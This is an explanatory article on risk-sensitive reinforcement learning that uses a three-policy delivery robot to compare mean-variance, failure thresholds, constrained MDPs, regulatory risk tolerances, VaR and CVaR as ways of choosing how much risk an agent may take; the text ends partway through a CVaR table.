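# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: choosing how much risk an agent may take

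## Why average return is not enough, and what a risk parameter does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. A designer assigns a numerical reward to the outcome of each step, and the agent is normally trained to get the highest total reward on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a rule that gives bad totals extra weight. Nearly every such rule contains a number, the risk parameter, that sets how much extra weight to give them. Somebody has to choose this number, and the choice affects how often the finished system fails and how much ordinary performance it loses in exchange for failing less often.

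### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each such move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the finite-horizon version, the agent takes a fixed number of steps, H.

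*Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, 2026) illustrates the model with a small grid called the Windy Cliff, eight squares long and four high. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and a cliff runs along the edge between them. Because of the wind, a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the cliff, and −0.01 for each step. The agent has 30 steps.

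A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step. An agent following such a policy on the Windy Cliff can head for the goal early on, then back away from the edge when three steps are left and the goal is out of reach. Policies can also use the history, such as the reward collected so far, and some forms of caution require this.

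The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(X_t, A_t, X_{t+1})$$

Here $X_t$ is the state and $A_t$ the action at step $t$. The wind varies, so the same policy yields different returns in different episodes. The return is therefore random, and its distribution (the possible values and their probabilities) describes everything the policy can bring about that affects the reward. Marthe plots this distribution for two paths, one along the cliff edge and one that takes a detour. The cliff path is shorter, so it incurs fewer step penalties and its good returns are higher, but more of its episodes end in a fall.

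### A robot with three policies

A delivery robot is easier for arithmetic than a windy grid, because each of its policies has at most two outcomes.

| Policy | Return of an ordinary delivery | Return if there is an accident | Probability of an accident | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −400 | 0.01 | 95 |
| Middle | 90 | −400 | 0.001 | 89.51 |
| Slow | 75 | no accidents | 0 | 75 |

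The mean return for Fast is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−400) = 95, and the same calculation for Middle gives 89.51. An agent that maximizes average return therefore chooses Fast. Its mean is about 6 per cent higher than Middle's, but its accident rate is ten times as high. In 10,000 deliveries, Fast has about 100 accidents, Middle about 10 and Slow none.

Fast is the right choice for some operators. A company that makes thousands of deliveries a day, and for which −400 is the full cost of an accident, will average very close to 95 a trip. But the average is not enough when the operator runs too few episodes for good and bad luck to even out, when a single accident could end the business, or when the harm falls on a pedestrian who doesn't benefit from the quicker deliveries. Marthe gives the examples of a treatment that has the best average recovery rate but severely harms a few patients, and an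 autonomous vehicle with a good average travel time but more collisions in rare situations. Farhi (2025) notes in *R2L* that high expected performance can coexist with a significant probability of catastrophic failure.

Engineers concerned about safety have traditionally judged a policy by its worst possible outcome. *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a historical survey by Wang and Chapman (2021), credits this approach with great success in aerospace. It suits systems whose disturbances have known and stable bounds, if the resulting policy is not too cautious to be useful. It does poorly on the robot. It picks Slow, and it cannot distinguish between Fast and Middle because both have a worst outcome of −400. If Slow had even a one-in-a-billion chance of the same accident, all three policies would tie.

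### What the parameter does

A risk criterion is a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number to maximise. The average and the worst case are both risk criteria, and neither has an adjustable parameter. Wang and Chapman use "risk-averse" for the criteria between these two, which have a parameter that sets how far they depart from the average.

One of the oldest examples comes from Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in the 1950s. It subtracts a multiple of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from the mean itself:

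$$E[R] - \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}[R]$$

The parameter is λ, and at λ = 0 the formula gives the plain average. The variance is about 2,475 for Fast, 240 for Middle and 0 for Slow. At λ = 0.01, the scores are roughly 70 for Fast, 87 for Middle and 75 for Slow, so Middle scores highest. Fast scores highest when λ is below about 0.0025, Middle when λ is between that and about 0.06, and Slow when λ is higher.

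Two features of this small calculation carry over to more serious criteria. First, the choice of policy changes in jumps, so different values of λ, such as 0.01 and 0.05 here, can give the same policy. Second, the values have no obvious meaning, and a fleet manager could not guess that λ = 0.01 corresponds to one accident in a thousand deliveries. A further defect is specific to variance, which penalises returns far above the mean as heavily as returns equally far below it.

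In other criteria, the parameter sets the return below which an episode counts as a failure, sets the fraction of worst outcomes to average over, or appears in the exponent of an exponential function. The boundaries between Fast, Middle and Slow differ by criterion, and later calculations with the robot locate them.

### Changing the reward or changing the criterion

A simpler way to make the robot careful is to penalise accidents more heavily. If an accident has return −L, the mean return is 99 − 0.01L for Fast and 89.91 − 0.001L for Middle. Middle overtakes Fast once L passes 1,010, and Slow overtakes Middle once L passes 14,910. An engineer can therefore obtain any of the three policies while still maximising the average, which raises the question of what a separate risk criterion adds.

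Adjusting the reward is a good option because every standard algorithm maximises the average, so nothing else has to change. And if an accident is worse than a reward of −400 implies, that figure is wrong, and no choice of criterion will properly correct it.

Any accident penalty also implies an attitude to risk, even if its designer never thought about one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reveals this attitude by comparing a safe option, such as staying parked, with a gamble between a successful trip and a crash. The test finds the crash probability q at which the two have the same expected reward. If a successful trip earns 100, a crash earns −400 and staying parked earns 0, then 100(1 − q) − 400q = 0, and q is 0.2. A robot that crashes on almost one trip in five therefore still scores better than one that never leaves the depot, which hardly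 any designer who chose −400 would have intended.

Knox and colleagues ran the test on nine reward functions from published research on autonomous driving. Seven of them gave a higher reward to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine favoured driving over parking at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which the paper exempts from real-world standards.) Designers might defend a low crash penalty on the grounds that a heavy one teaches an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training, and need not leave the wrong penalty in the final reward.

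The first argument for a separate criterion is that it makes clear what the reward measures. Knox and colleagues recommend that rewards measure outcomes and leave out hints about how to achieve them. If an accident costs 400 but the penalty is 1,500, the penalty combines the measured cost with added caution, and a later reader cannot tell how much of it is each. If the reward is −400 and the caution is in the criterion, the reader can inspect both.

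A reward function also cannot always reproduce risk-averse preferences. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a choice between a reliable 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, yet many people would take the 5. Economists model such a preference with a concave utility function, which flattens as the total grows, so that going from 5 to 11 adds less utility than going from 0 to 5. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no step-by-step reward has a total equal to that utility of the original total. They work with returns in which each reward's weight is a fraction γ of the weight of the one before. If γ is at least 0.5, and two reward functions rank every conceivable course of events in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. This rules out the exponential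 utility and the other standard risk-averse utilities, because they are nonlinear.

Suppose the robot's worst returns come from a dozen small delays rather than one crash. The twelfth delay matters far more than the first, because by then the robot is close to a bad return for the day, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same for both. The designer could add the running total of rewards to the state, but that would make the problem larger.

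The theorem still allows a reward function to control risk in some cases. Skalse and Abate note that for any single deterministic policy that does not change over time, some reward function makes it the best one. A new reward can also express a preference about risk when the environment limits which sequences of events can occur, for example when it branches like a tree. The three-policy robot is an easy case of this kind because all of its harm comes from one recognisable event, which a designer can penalise. But building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in another one.

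This also resolves an apparent conflict with decision theory, in which a rational agent's utility function already includes its attitude to risk, so no separate criterion is needed. That is true when utility is assigned to the whole episode, but a sum of step-by-step rewards can express less. It is therefore sensible to correct the reward until it accurately reflects the harm, and to use the criterion for any caution still needed.

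### Chance and ignorance

So far we have treated the robot's accident probabilities as known. In practice someone has to estimate them, which introduces a second kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the process. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that outcomes vary from episode to episode even for someone who knows the MDP perfectly, and that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *SENTINEL* (2021) makes the same distinction for a learning agent, whose epistemic risk vanishes as it learns the true model while the aleatoric risk stays.

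Suppose the accident rate of 0.01 for Fast comes from a short trial, and the true rate is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The mean return is then either 99 or 91, and the average of the two is again 95. This average hides our uncertainty about the rate, just as it hid the accidents. We could find the true rate with a longer trial, but we still could not predict which deliveries will end in accidents.

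A risk criterion can address chance within a known model or uncertainty about which model is true. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies an exponential utility first to the return within a given model and then to the uncertainty about the model, which it describes as the more pertinent risk for a learning agent. Most of the theory of risk parameters concerns chance within a known model. A parameter chosen on that basis gives no protection if the model is wrong, which is one reason to test the policy afterwards.

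### Where the criteria came from

The tools for handling risk are older than reinforcement learning. Wang and Chapman trace expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought risk into MDPs in 1972 with the exponential criterion, $(1/\beta)\log E[\exp(\beta R)]$, which is risk-averse when its parameter β is negative. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) reports that this criterion became the standard approach to risk-averse control and that researchers have studied it for decades.

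Wang and Chapman credit Matthias Heger with introducing several risk criteria to machine learning in 1994. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. They also saw no obvious way to turn the exponential criterion into an algorithm that learns from experience without a model of the environment. So instead of the return, they transformed the temporal differences, the errors between successive predictions that many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from. They proved that the resulting algorithms converge under the usual conditions.

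Researchers in finance and operations research developed measures of how bad the worst outcomes are. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which took its modern form in the early 2000s. It is the average over the worst outcomes, with the fraction to include chosen in advance. Interest in CVaR then spread to control and robotics. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) observed that roboticists had paid little attention to what makes a risk measure good, and proposed axioms that a risk measure should satisfy.

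Half a century of this work has produced many criteria, but none is clearly the best. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) say that a criterion should be both meaningful for real decisions and tractable in an MDP. The criteria that practitioners prefer, such as the chance of falling below a threshold or CVaR, are meaningful but hard to optimise. The best policy for them usually depends on the reward accumulated so far, and keeping track of that makes all but very simple problems intractable. The exponential criterion is tractable because a computer can optimise it step by step, much as it does the average, but its parameter β is hard to interpret. A fleet manager can say that one accident in a thousand deliveries is tolerable and one in a hundred is not, but would struggle to say whether β = −0.001 or β = −0.01 expresses that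 view.

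## Stating the outcome to avoid and how often it may happen

A fleet manager who tolerates one accident in a thousand deliveries has decided what counts as a failure and how often it may happen. Both decisions can be expressed as numbers without β. If the failure is a low return, the manager picks a threshold T, and an episode fails when its return is T or less. The manager also picks δ, the highest probability of failure they will accept. The agent's designers need T and δ to judge the result, even if they train the agent with a different criterion.

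### A low return or a separate event

Sometimes the outcome to avoid is a bad total. Marthe and colleagues give the example of a farmer who asks how likely the harvest is to come in below 2 tons. A good yield from one field makes up for a poor yield from another, so only the total matters.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a limit. The return measures the plant's yield, but no later success makes up for an explosion. They think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the return, for example when human lives are at stake, so they treat the explosion as a separate event with its own probability.

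A threshold on return can fail to guard against a harm if ordinary gains can cancel it. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot treats a day of 50 deliveries as one episode and sets T = 0. A day on the Fast policy with one accident still returns 49 × 100 − 400 = 4,500. The chance of at least one accident in a day is almost 40 per cent, but the return does not fall to 0 until the tenth accident, and the chance of ten accidents in a day is below one in ten billion. A threshold on the day's return is therefore a reasonable way to protect the operator's cash flow, but it does not protect pedestrians.

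Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, built both kinds of caution into an agent that trains in simulators and then adapts to a setting where failures are serious. One version plans for the low end of the predicted rewards. It needs only the reward function, and it often avoids catastrophes because they also lower the reward, as when a car hits a wall and never reaches its goal. But it can miss a catastrophe that earns a high reward. In the paper's example, a car that cuts a corner with its wheels on the curb may do well at the task even though the designer regards this as a catastrophe. The other version can avoid such cases because it subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophic state, but it requires someone to label each state in the training data as safe or unsafe.

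### Minimising the chance of failure

The most direct way to use a threshold is to look for the policy with the smallest P(R ≤ T). Marthe and colleagues call this probability the most intuitive measure of risk. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (2023) calls it the "outage probability" and proposes minimizing it instead of optimizing the average. For the robot, where each delivery is one episode, the result depends heavily on T.

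| Threshold T | P(R ≤ T), Fast | P(R ≤ T), Middle | P(R ≤ T), Slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 | Slow |
| 80 | 1% | 0.1% | 100% | Middle |
| 95 | 1% | 100% | 100% | Fast |

In this example, raising T moves the robot from its safest policy to its most dangerous one, even though a higher T looks like a stricter standard. At T = 95, an uneventful Middle delivery counts as a failure because its return is 90, and only Fast has any chance of success. A manager should therefore set T at the point where harm begins, not at the performance they hope for, which would produce a reckless policy.

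With T at 0, the objective gives no weight to ordinary performance, so it would pick Slow even if Middle had only one accident in a billion deliveries. Few operators want that. Geibel and Wysotzki write that minimum risk is generally not the goal, and that a user wants to specify how much risk to accept.

### Maximising the average under a cap

Their alternative keeps the average return as the objective and adds a limit on risk. They mark certain states as error states, which end the episode, and define a policy's risk as the probability that the agent ever enters one. The agent then maximises its expected return over the policies whose risk is at most a number the user chooses, written here as δ.

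Geibel and Wysotzki considered attaching a large negative reward to the error states, but objected that the designer would then not know how probable an error is. The older criteria do not help much either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible does not necessarily have a higher variance than one that heads for the goal, so penalising variance can fail to discourage the dangerous policy.

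They tried the method on a grid of 36 squares, with error states along two edges and two goals, one next to the error states and one in a safer part. Each move had a 0.21 probability of not going as intended, and the probability of reaching an error state was capped at 0.13 from every other square. The policy with the highest average value, 0.46, exceeded the cap from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the cap from every square, partly by going to the more distant goal, and had an average value of 0.442. Their algorithm settled on a policy between the two that also met the cap.

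Applying the cap from every square is stricter than applying it only from the start. With a cap only at the start, the agent may sometimes enter a very dangerous position if this happens rarely enough.

The general form of such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides a reward, each step has one or more costs $c_i$, and each cost has a budget $d_i$:

$$\max_\pi \; E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t c_{i,t}\Big] \le d_i$$

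Geibel and Wysotzki fit error states into this form by adding a final resting state. They assign a cost of 1 to the step from an error state to the resting state and 0 to every other step. An episode can contain that step only once, so its total cost is either 1 or 0, and the expected total cost equals the probability of an error. Setting the budget to δ therefore caps that probability at δ.

The equality holds only if future costs count in full. Many algorithms discount later costs by a factor γ per step, and at γ = 0.99 an accident 200 steps ahead counts for 13 per cent of its probability. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore calls for undiscounted probabilities for safety, and adds that naive learning methods can then oscillate. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a compromise in which the agent learns with a discounted risk but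 uses the undiscounted risk to decide whether a policy meets the cap.

The equality also fails if the process carries on after a violation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process with a maximum temperature, and warns that a constrained MDP limits only the expected cost over many episodes and does not rule out individual violations. Suppose the cost is 1 for each minute above the maximum, and the budget is half a minute per batch. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of overheating each batch for 50 minutes meets the budget, and so does a policy with a 50 per cent chance of overheating each batch for one minute.

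If the cost counts unsafe steps, limiting its expected value to δ also keeps the chance of at least one unsafe step at or below δ, because that chance is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and their proof extends to discounted costs with a small allowance. They also note that the two constraints are not equivalent. The policy that overheats one batch in a hundred would satisfy a 1 per cent limit on the probability, but its expected 0.5 unsafe minutes are far above a limit of 0.01. Mestres and colleagues still used the stricter constraint, on expected cost, to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, because learning tended to stall when the only signal was whether an episode had contained a violation.

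### The robot under a cap

If failure means R ≤ 0, the manager's statement can be written directly as the constraint P(R ≤ 0) ≤ δ. At δ = 1 per cent, Fast is admissible and has the highest mean, 95. At 0.1 per cent, Fast is no longer admissible and Middle is best, with a mean of 89.51. Below 0.1 per cent, only Slow is admissible. If even Slow had a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident, a cap of exactly 0 would rule out every policy, which is a reason to be wary of specifying "never".

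An engineer could get the same policies by penalising accidents in the reward, since any penalty between 1,010 and 14,910 has the same effect as a cap of 0.1 per cent. But the engineer can calculate that range only because the robot has three policies with known accident rates. Mestres and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they taught the humanoid to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres. A standard training algorithm with a penalty for violations did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty was weighted correctly. However, they found that the right weight varied a great deal between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. In the drone experiment, heavier penalties made training unstable.

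Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm searches for the weight ξ automatically. It scores each policy by multiplying its value by ξ and subtracting its risk. It starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, then raises ξ in small steps and stops when the risk passes the cap. For the robot with a cap of 0.5 per cent, the search would start at Slow and switch to Middle when ξ is about 0.00007. The next switch, to Fast at about 0.0016, would break the cap, so the algorithm would return Middle.

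### Choosing a policy by lot

The robot can do better than Middle on that problem if it may choose at random before each delivery, using Fast with probability p and Middle otherwise. The accident probability is then 0.01p + 0.001(1 − p), which equals 0.005 when p is 4/9. At that value, the mean return is about 92, compared with 89.51 for Middle alone, and the policy still meets the cap.

Randomised policies are typical of constrained problems. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the optimal policy of a constrained MDP may randomise in as many states as there are constraints. With a single cap, the agent may choose randomly between two actions in one state.

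McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects that randomised policies can behave undesirably, as when a self-driving car changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are predictable, and he argues that people can trust them more easily. They are also harder to compute. Under expected-cost constraints, linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case exactly. McMahan gives an efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal deterministic policies. It can cap the probability of an error state, because that probability is an expected cost, but it can't directly cap the probability that an accumulated total exceeds a limit. Geibel and Wysotzki also use only deterministic policies, for efficiency and predictability.

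Whether the lottery is acceptable depends on what the cap applies to. If it limits the number of accidents across the fleet, the mixture complies, since 10,000 deliveries produce about 50. If it limits the risk of each delivery, the mixture complies only until the policy is drawn. After that, 44 per cent of deliveries go out with a known accident risk of 1 per cent, twice what the operator said it would allow. After a crash, the operator would have to explain that a random number chose the faster policy.

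The operator can get the same average without a lottery by using Fast on four deliveries in every nine. Reserving Fast for the routes where speed is least dangerous would be better still, because it should lower the accident rate below the calculated one. The operator could also use Middle throughout and give up about 2.4 per delivery, which seems a small loss for a policy that is simple to explain.

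### What a bare threshold leaves out

Once a return is below T, how far below does not affect the failure probability. Suppose the robot has a fourth policy that returns 95 on 99.95 per cent of deliveries and −100,000 on the rest. At T = 80 its failure probability is 0.05 per cent, half of Middle's, so an agent that minimises P(R ≤ 80) would choose it, although its mean return is only about 45. Maximising the mean under a cap on failure probability gives some protection, because the size of the loss lowers the mean even though it does not affect whether the policy meets the cap.

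*Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) has a more thorough remedy, a penalty that grows with the shortfall. A return x scores

$$x - \lambda \max(T - x,\, 0)$$

so a return above T keeps its value, and each unit below T costs an extra λ. At T = 50 and λ = 2, the average scores are about 89 for Middle, 86 for Fast, 75 for Slow and −55 for the fourth policy. The price is a second parameter, which somebody also has to choose.

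A threshold also encourages an agent to take more risk the further it falls behind. Suppose the robot has two deliveries to make and fails if their total return is 170 or less. If the first returned 100, it needs more than 70 from the second, and Slow is certain to provide that. If the first returned 90, it needs more than 80, and Middle is best. If the first returned 75, it needs more than 95, and only Fast can provide that. After an accident on the first delivery, no policy can reach the target, so all three are equally good by this measure and the robot has no reason to avoid a second accident.

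The best action thus depends on how much of the target remains. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) proves this in general for policies that minimise the chance of missing a target, and finds these policies by adding the remaining amount to the state.

The shortfall penalty removes the incentive to gamble. It is concave, so a gamble never scores higher than a sure return that equals or exceeds the gamble's mean. Defining the harm as an event also helps, because a crash counts the same even after a slow start to the day. However, this definition doesn't help after the first failure. Geibel and Wysotzki end the episode at that point because later violations cannot raise the probability of failure. When a second accident would hurt a second person, the designer should penalize the number of accidents instead.

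### When the target is uncertain

Part of the trouble comes from treating T as known exactly. A company rarely survives a loss of 399 but goes bankrupt at 400. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi, 1996) and *Decision Analysis Using Targets Instead of Utility Functions* (Robert Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) work out what happens when the target is random.

Call the random target τ, and let F(x) be the probability that τ is at most x. A return of x then meets the target with probability F(x). If τ is independent of the return R, averaging over both gives

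$$P(R \ge \tau) = E[F(R)]$$

The right-hand side is an expected utility with F as the utility function. Conversely, any bounded, increasing utility function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the distribution function of some target, given a technical condition on jumps. Maximising expected utility is therefore equivalent to maximising the chance of beating an uncertain target. A fixed threshold is the special case in which F jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and this jump causes both the indifference to the depth of a shortfall and the gambling.

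Suppose the robot's target is equally likely to lie anywhere between −400 and 100. Fast then has a 99 per cent chance of beating it, Middle 97.9 per cent and Slow 95 per cent. This matches the ranking by mean return, because a uniform target makes utility linear in return. Now suppose the operator thinks the target has a 95 per cent chance of lying between −400 and 0 and a 5 per cent chance of lying between 0 and 100, evenly spread within each range. Fast then has a 99 per cent chance of success, Middle 99.4 per cent and Slow 98.75 per cent, so Middle ranks first. The operator has become risk-averse because they think low targets are more likely than high ones.

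Using a distribution for τ is a good but incomplete reply to the complaint that thresholds are crude. Once an outcome falls below the lowest possible target, further losses still make no difference. A bell-shaped distribution produces a utility function that curves upwards below the distribution's peak, so an agent in that region will still gamble. The operator also has to supply a whole distribution instead of one number. The method may be most useful as a check on T, because if moderate doubt about the threshold changes the policy, the policy depends too heavily on the exact value chosen.

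### From one episode to many

People tend to think about safety per year or per fleet, while an agent's designer needs a δ per episode. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in N episodes is

$$1 - (1 - \delta)^N$$

and the average number of failures is Nδ.

| Deliveries | At least one accident, Fast | At least one accident, Middle | Average number, Fast | Average number, Middle |
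|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 99.995% | 100 | 10 |

Slow has no accidents in any row. Over 10,000 deliveries, both Fast and Middle are almost certain to crash at least once, so the average number of accidents is more informative for a large fleet. An operator can also use the formula to find the δ that meets a target. Keeping the chance of any accident in 10,000 deliveries to 1 per cent requires a δ of about one in a million.

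Independence is a strong assumption, because ice on the roads or a faulty software update can affect every robot on the same day. Uncertainty about δ has a similar effect. If Fast's accident rate is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018, the average number of accidents in 100 deliveries is still 1, but the chance of at least one falls from 63 to 51 per cent. Runs with no accidents become more common, but so do runs with several. An operator that could survive one accident but not three is therefore worse off, even though the chance of at least one accident has fallen.

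### Where acceptable levels come from

Regulators have put numbers on tolerable harm for decades. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into three regions by an individual's chance of death per year. A risk is normally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these levels, it is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

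HSE proposes a separate criterion for disasters, which treats an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this criterion on a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk from these installations, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

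HSE describes all these figures as guidelines and adds that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction, one of the more dangerous industries, was 1 in 21,438 per year. A manager who copied the limit for workers into a specification would be allowing over twenty times that rate.

To use an annual limit, the operator has to convert it into an accident probability per delivery, δ. Suppose the robots make 10,000 deliveries a year in a district of 5,000 residents, and one accident in a hundred kills a resident, with everyone equally likely to be the victim. Fast then causes about one death a year, an individual risk of 1 in 5,000, which is over the limit for the public. Middle causes a death every ten years on average, an individual risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. The limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to half a death a year, or 50 accidents, which gives a δ of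 0.5 per cent. The broadly acceptable level corresponds to 0.005 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that everyone is equally exposed. Someone who crosses the robots' route every morning runs a much higher risk than the average resident.

Official limits thus leave a hundredfold range for δ, and within that range HSE weighs the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, values avoiding one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A statistical death is a sum of small risks, so removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of death from each of a thousand people avoids one. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the guidance mentions a suggested upper value of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit.

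If one unit of return is £1, Middle fails the test. Multiplying its accident probability of 0.001 by a 1-in-100 chance of death and by £1.65 million gives £16.50 of expected harm per delivery. Switching to Slow removes that harm and costs £14.51 in mean return. The operator should therefore switch, even without any allowance for disproportion and even though Middle is well within the limit for the public. A cap is the highest risk allowed, and setting δ at the cap is seldom the right choice.

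Aviation measures risk per hour of flight. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing that objective equally among the conditions allows each one at most one accident per billion hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same unit in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its circular on the design and analysis of aircraft systems, which has a section on calculating the average probability per flight hour.

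Dividing the accepted risk among hazards matters for a learning agent too. If a robot can hit a pedestrian, block an ambulance or set fire to its battery, and the operator accepts a total probability of 0.3 per cent, each hazard might get 0.1 per cent. The probability that at least one of them happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the hazards are independent. But nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion by trial runs alone, and even one in a thousand takes a good deal of testing.

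### Who sets the tolerance

Guidance on AI has no equivalent of these numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation, or of another party involved with an AI system, to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The framework does not prescribe a level, but says that tolerance depends on the context and use, and that laws, industry norms, communities and policymakers can influence it. Where no established guidelines exist, it leaves the organisation to define a reasonable tolerance. Under the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers of the most capable models who sign the code also undertake to define their own criteria for accepting a risk and to justify them.

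There is a case for this, because the developer knows the system best and a single number could hardly suit both a warehouse robot and a medical device. But "readiness to bear the risk" fits an investor better than the operator of a delivery robot, because pedestrians bear most of the robot's risk. HSE says its boundaries come from long deliberation and negotiation, and reflect the preferences of the people affected as well as what is practicable. An operator that sets δ alone, from its own accounts, skips that deliberation and negotiation.

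## Measuring the bad tail: value at risk and conditional value at risk

A cap on failure fixes a return T and limits how often the agent's return may fall that low. The operator can also fix a fraction α of episodes to count as the worst, and measure how low the return gets in them. Value at risk (VaR) is the return that separates these worst episodes from the rest, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within them.

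### Value at risk

For a return R, Marthe defines VaR as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \inf\{\tau : P(R \le \tau) > \alpha\}$$

If we rank all possible episodes from worst to best, the VaR is the return at the point where we have counted a fraction α of them, starting from the worst. At α = 5 per cent, at least 95 per cent of episodes return this much or more. VaR is the inverse of the failure probability P(R ≤ T), since it gives the return for a chosen probability α instead of the probability for a chosen return T.

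Accidents make up the worst 1 per cent of Fast's deliveries, so its 5th-percentile return comes from a delivery without an accident, and its VaR at 5 per cent is 100. Middle's VaR is 90 and Slow's is 75. Maximising VaR at 5 per cent therefore selects Fast, the policy with the most accidents, and would do so even if the return from an accident were −400 million. When α drops below 1 per cent, Fast's VaR becomes −400 and Middle ranks first. Below 0.1 per cent, Slow ranks first. Tightening a cap on P(R ≤ 0) changes the selected policy at almost the same points, and it has the same weakness, since neither measure depends on how bad the accidents are.

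VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, as Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*. They find it strange that this minimum was what financial risk managers asked about most often. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The second option is better when judged by VaR at 30 per cent, because 1.99 is less than 2.

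Marthe attributes VaR's popularity to its simplicity and notes its central place in the Basel II rules for banks. Critics said VaR was inadequate in the 2008 financial crisis, partly because it is insensitive to extreme losses. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

### Conditional value at risk

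CVaR averages VaR over all levels up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case return as α approaches 0. It is never higher than the value at risk (VaR) at the same level.

The worst 5 per cent of Fast's deliveries consists of the accidents, which are 1 per cent of all deliveries, and ordinary deliveries making up the other 4 per cent. The average over these is (0.01 × (−400) + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = 0. The same calculation for any α gives

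- Fast: 100 − 5/α, for α of at least 0.01
- Middle: 90 − 0.49/α, for α of at least 0.001
- Slow: 75

| α | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 89.5 | 75 | Fast |
| 50% | 90 | 89.0 | 75 | Fast |
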